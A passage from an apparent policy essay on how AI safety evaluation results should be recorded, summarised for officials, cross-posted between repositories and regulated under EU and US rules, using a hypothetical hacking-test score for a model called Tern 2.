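Software could do about half of the work. A harness already has the limits, the outcome of each task and the original score, and it can calculate the confidence interval and the hash. The converter can add its own version number. People would still have to write down the risk claim, the effort, the evaluators' interests and the reasons for withholding anything.

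Whether all twelve items are required should depend on how a result is used. A repository can accept "Tern 2, LockTest, 15%" as a record of what somebody published, while a regulator or customer who wants evidence that Tern 2 is safe can insist on the full record. Requiring all twelve items for every result would exclude most existing results, as stricter rules would have done in Every Eval Ever. If the items were always optional, developers could leave out whatever is inconvenient.

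Required fields also invite empty answers. A developer can write "extensive efforts were made to elicit capabilities" in the field for effort and technically comply. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this with concrete questions. For example, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed a test's answer key, rather than how the developers made the test. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid rules can encourage gaming or limit innovation. Concrete questions probably reduce empty answers, but they need regular revision because testing methods change quickly.

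The network's best practice guidance leaves open which steps evaluators with few resources should put first. A sensible rule is to start with whatever nobody can reconstruct later. Researchers who have the transcripts can count refusals or measure the grader's errors years afterwards. But a threshold chosen after the test is worth much less than one chosen before it, and it may be impossible to find out later which filters an online service was using during the test. An evaluator with time for only three items should therefore write down the risk claim and its threshold, record the exact model and safeguards, and save the transcripts.

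### Summaries for people in a hurry

Officials can't read twelve fields for every test of every model. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said policymakers have little time and read evaluation reports at a high level. All the policy specialists interviewed by Reuel and colleagues wanted clear conclusions.

Evaluation Cards displays the same record in two ways. The research mode lists missing settings and differences between tests, for example "Scores diverge by 0.07 across different setups: Temperature, Shot Count". The summary mode, which readers see first, describes a missing setting as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Every reader can switch to the research mode. The EvalEval Coalition also offers separate guides for policymakers, journalists, the general public and others, starting from the page *How to use Evaluation Cards*.

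This design is good because correcting the record corrects both displays. The evidence that it helps readers is still limited, mainly to favourable comments from interviewees, and more systematic user studies are planned. Some summaries are too short for safety results. The summary mode reduces the description of a metric to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher." On a hacking test, a high rank may mean that a model is more dangerous, and a hurried official could easily take the rank as praise.

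For Tern 2, a better summary would be: "The model solved 15% of hacking tasks. Half of the tasks ended in refusals, crashes or runs that hit a limit, so the score does not show that it lacks the ability." A program could write this summary from the outcome counts alone.

Cross-posting is another compromise. A contributor can store the full record in Every Eval Ever and send the score to Community Evals, where it appears on the model's page with a link back to the record. The program that does this copies only the dataset, task, score and date into Community Evals' main fields. It flags a conflict if Community Evals already has a different score for the same model and task, and it submits nothing until a person approves the changes.

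The arrangement would need some changes for safety results. The link is optional, so a score is valid without it. The program supports only four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K), all of which test knowledge or reasoning. According to the EvalEval Coalition, a model's owner can also hide results on the model's page. That may be reasonable for spam or mistakes, but it would let a developer hide a bad safety result from the people most likely to be considering the model. The full record would remain in Every Eval Ever, but far fewer of those people would look there.

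STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself, so that nothing important gets lost between documents. A single document is easier to read and doesn't depend on a working link, but software can't keep hundreds of them up to date. Safety results should probably be shared as a score with a required link to the full report and one required warning. For example, if half of the tasks produced no usable result, that fact should accompany the score wherever anyone copies it.

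### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to a legal standard for safety evaluations. According to the AAIMES Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result follows from the test), external validity (the result applies outside the test) and reproducibility (the result is the same when someone repeats the test).

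Staufer and colleagues compared 21 laws, policies and other frameworks in 2025. Only two required or recommended reporting on all nine kinds of context in an Audit Card: the EU's AI Act, read together with the third draft of the code, and an international report on AI safety. The other 19 left out the evaluators' access and resources entirely. Staufer and colleagues thought that future guidance should be more specific and include templates.

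These EU requirements cover the quality of tests and the contents of reports, but they do not set a format for results. Two companies could both show that their evaluations were valid and reproducible even if one counted refusals as failures and the other left them out.

In the United States, the NIST guidance and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are both voluntary. Under the accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could include a format for safety results, but they don't have to.

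Regulators could ask for the twelve items without inventing their own file format, since Every Eval Ever already has places for several of them and could be extended to cover the rest. If the EU, the United States and each company's auditor design separate forms, evaluators will have to convert their results again for each one.
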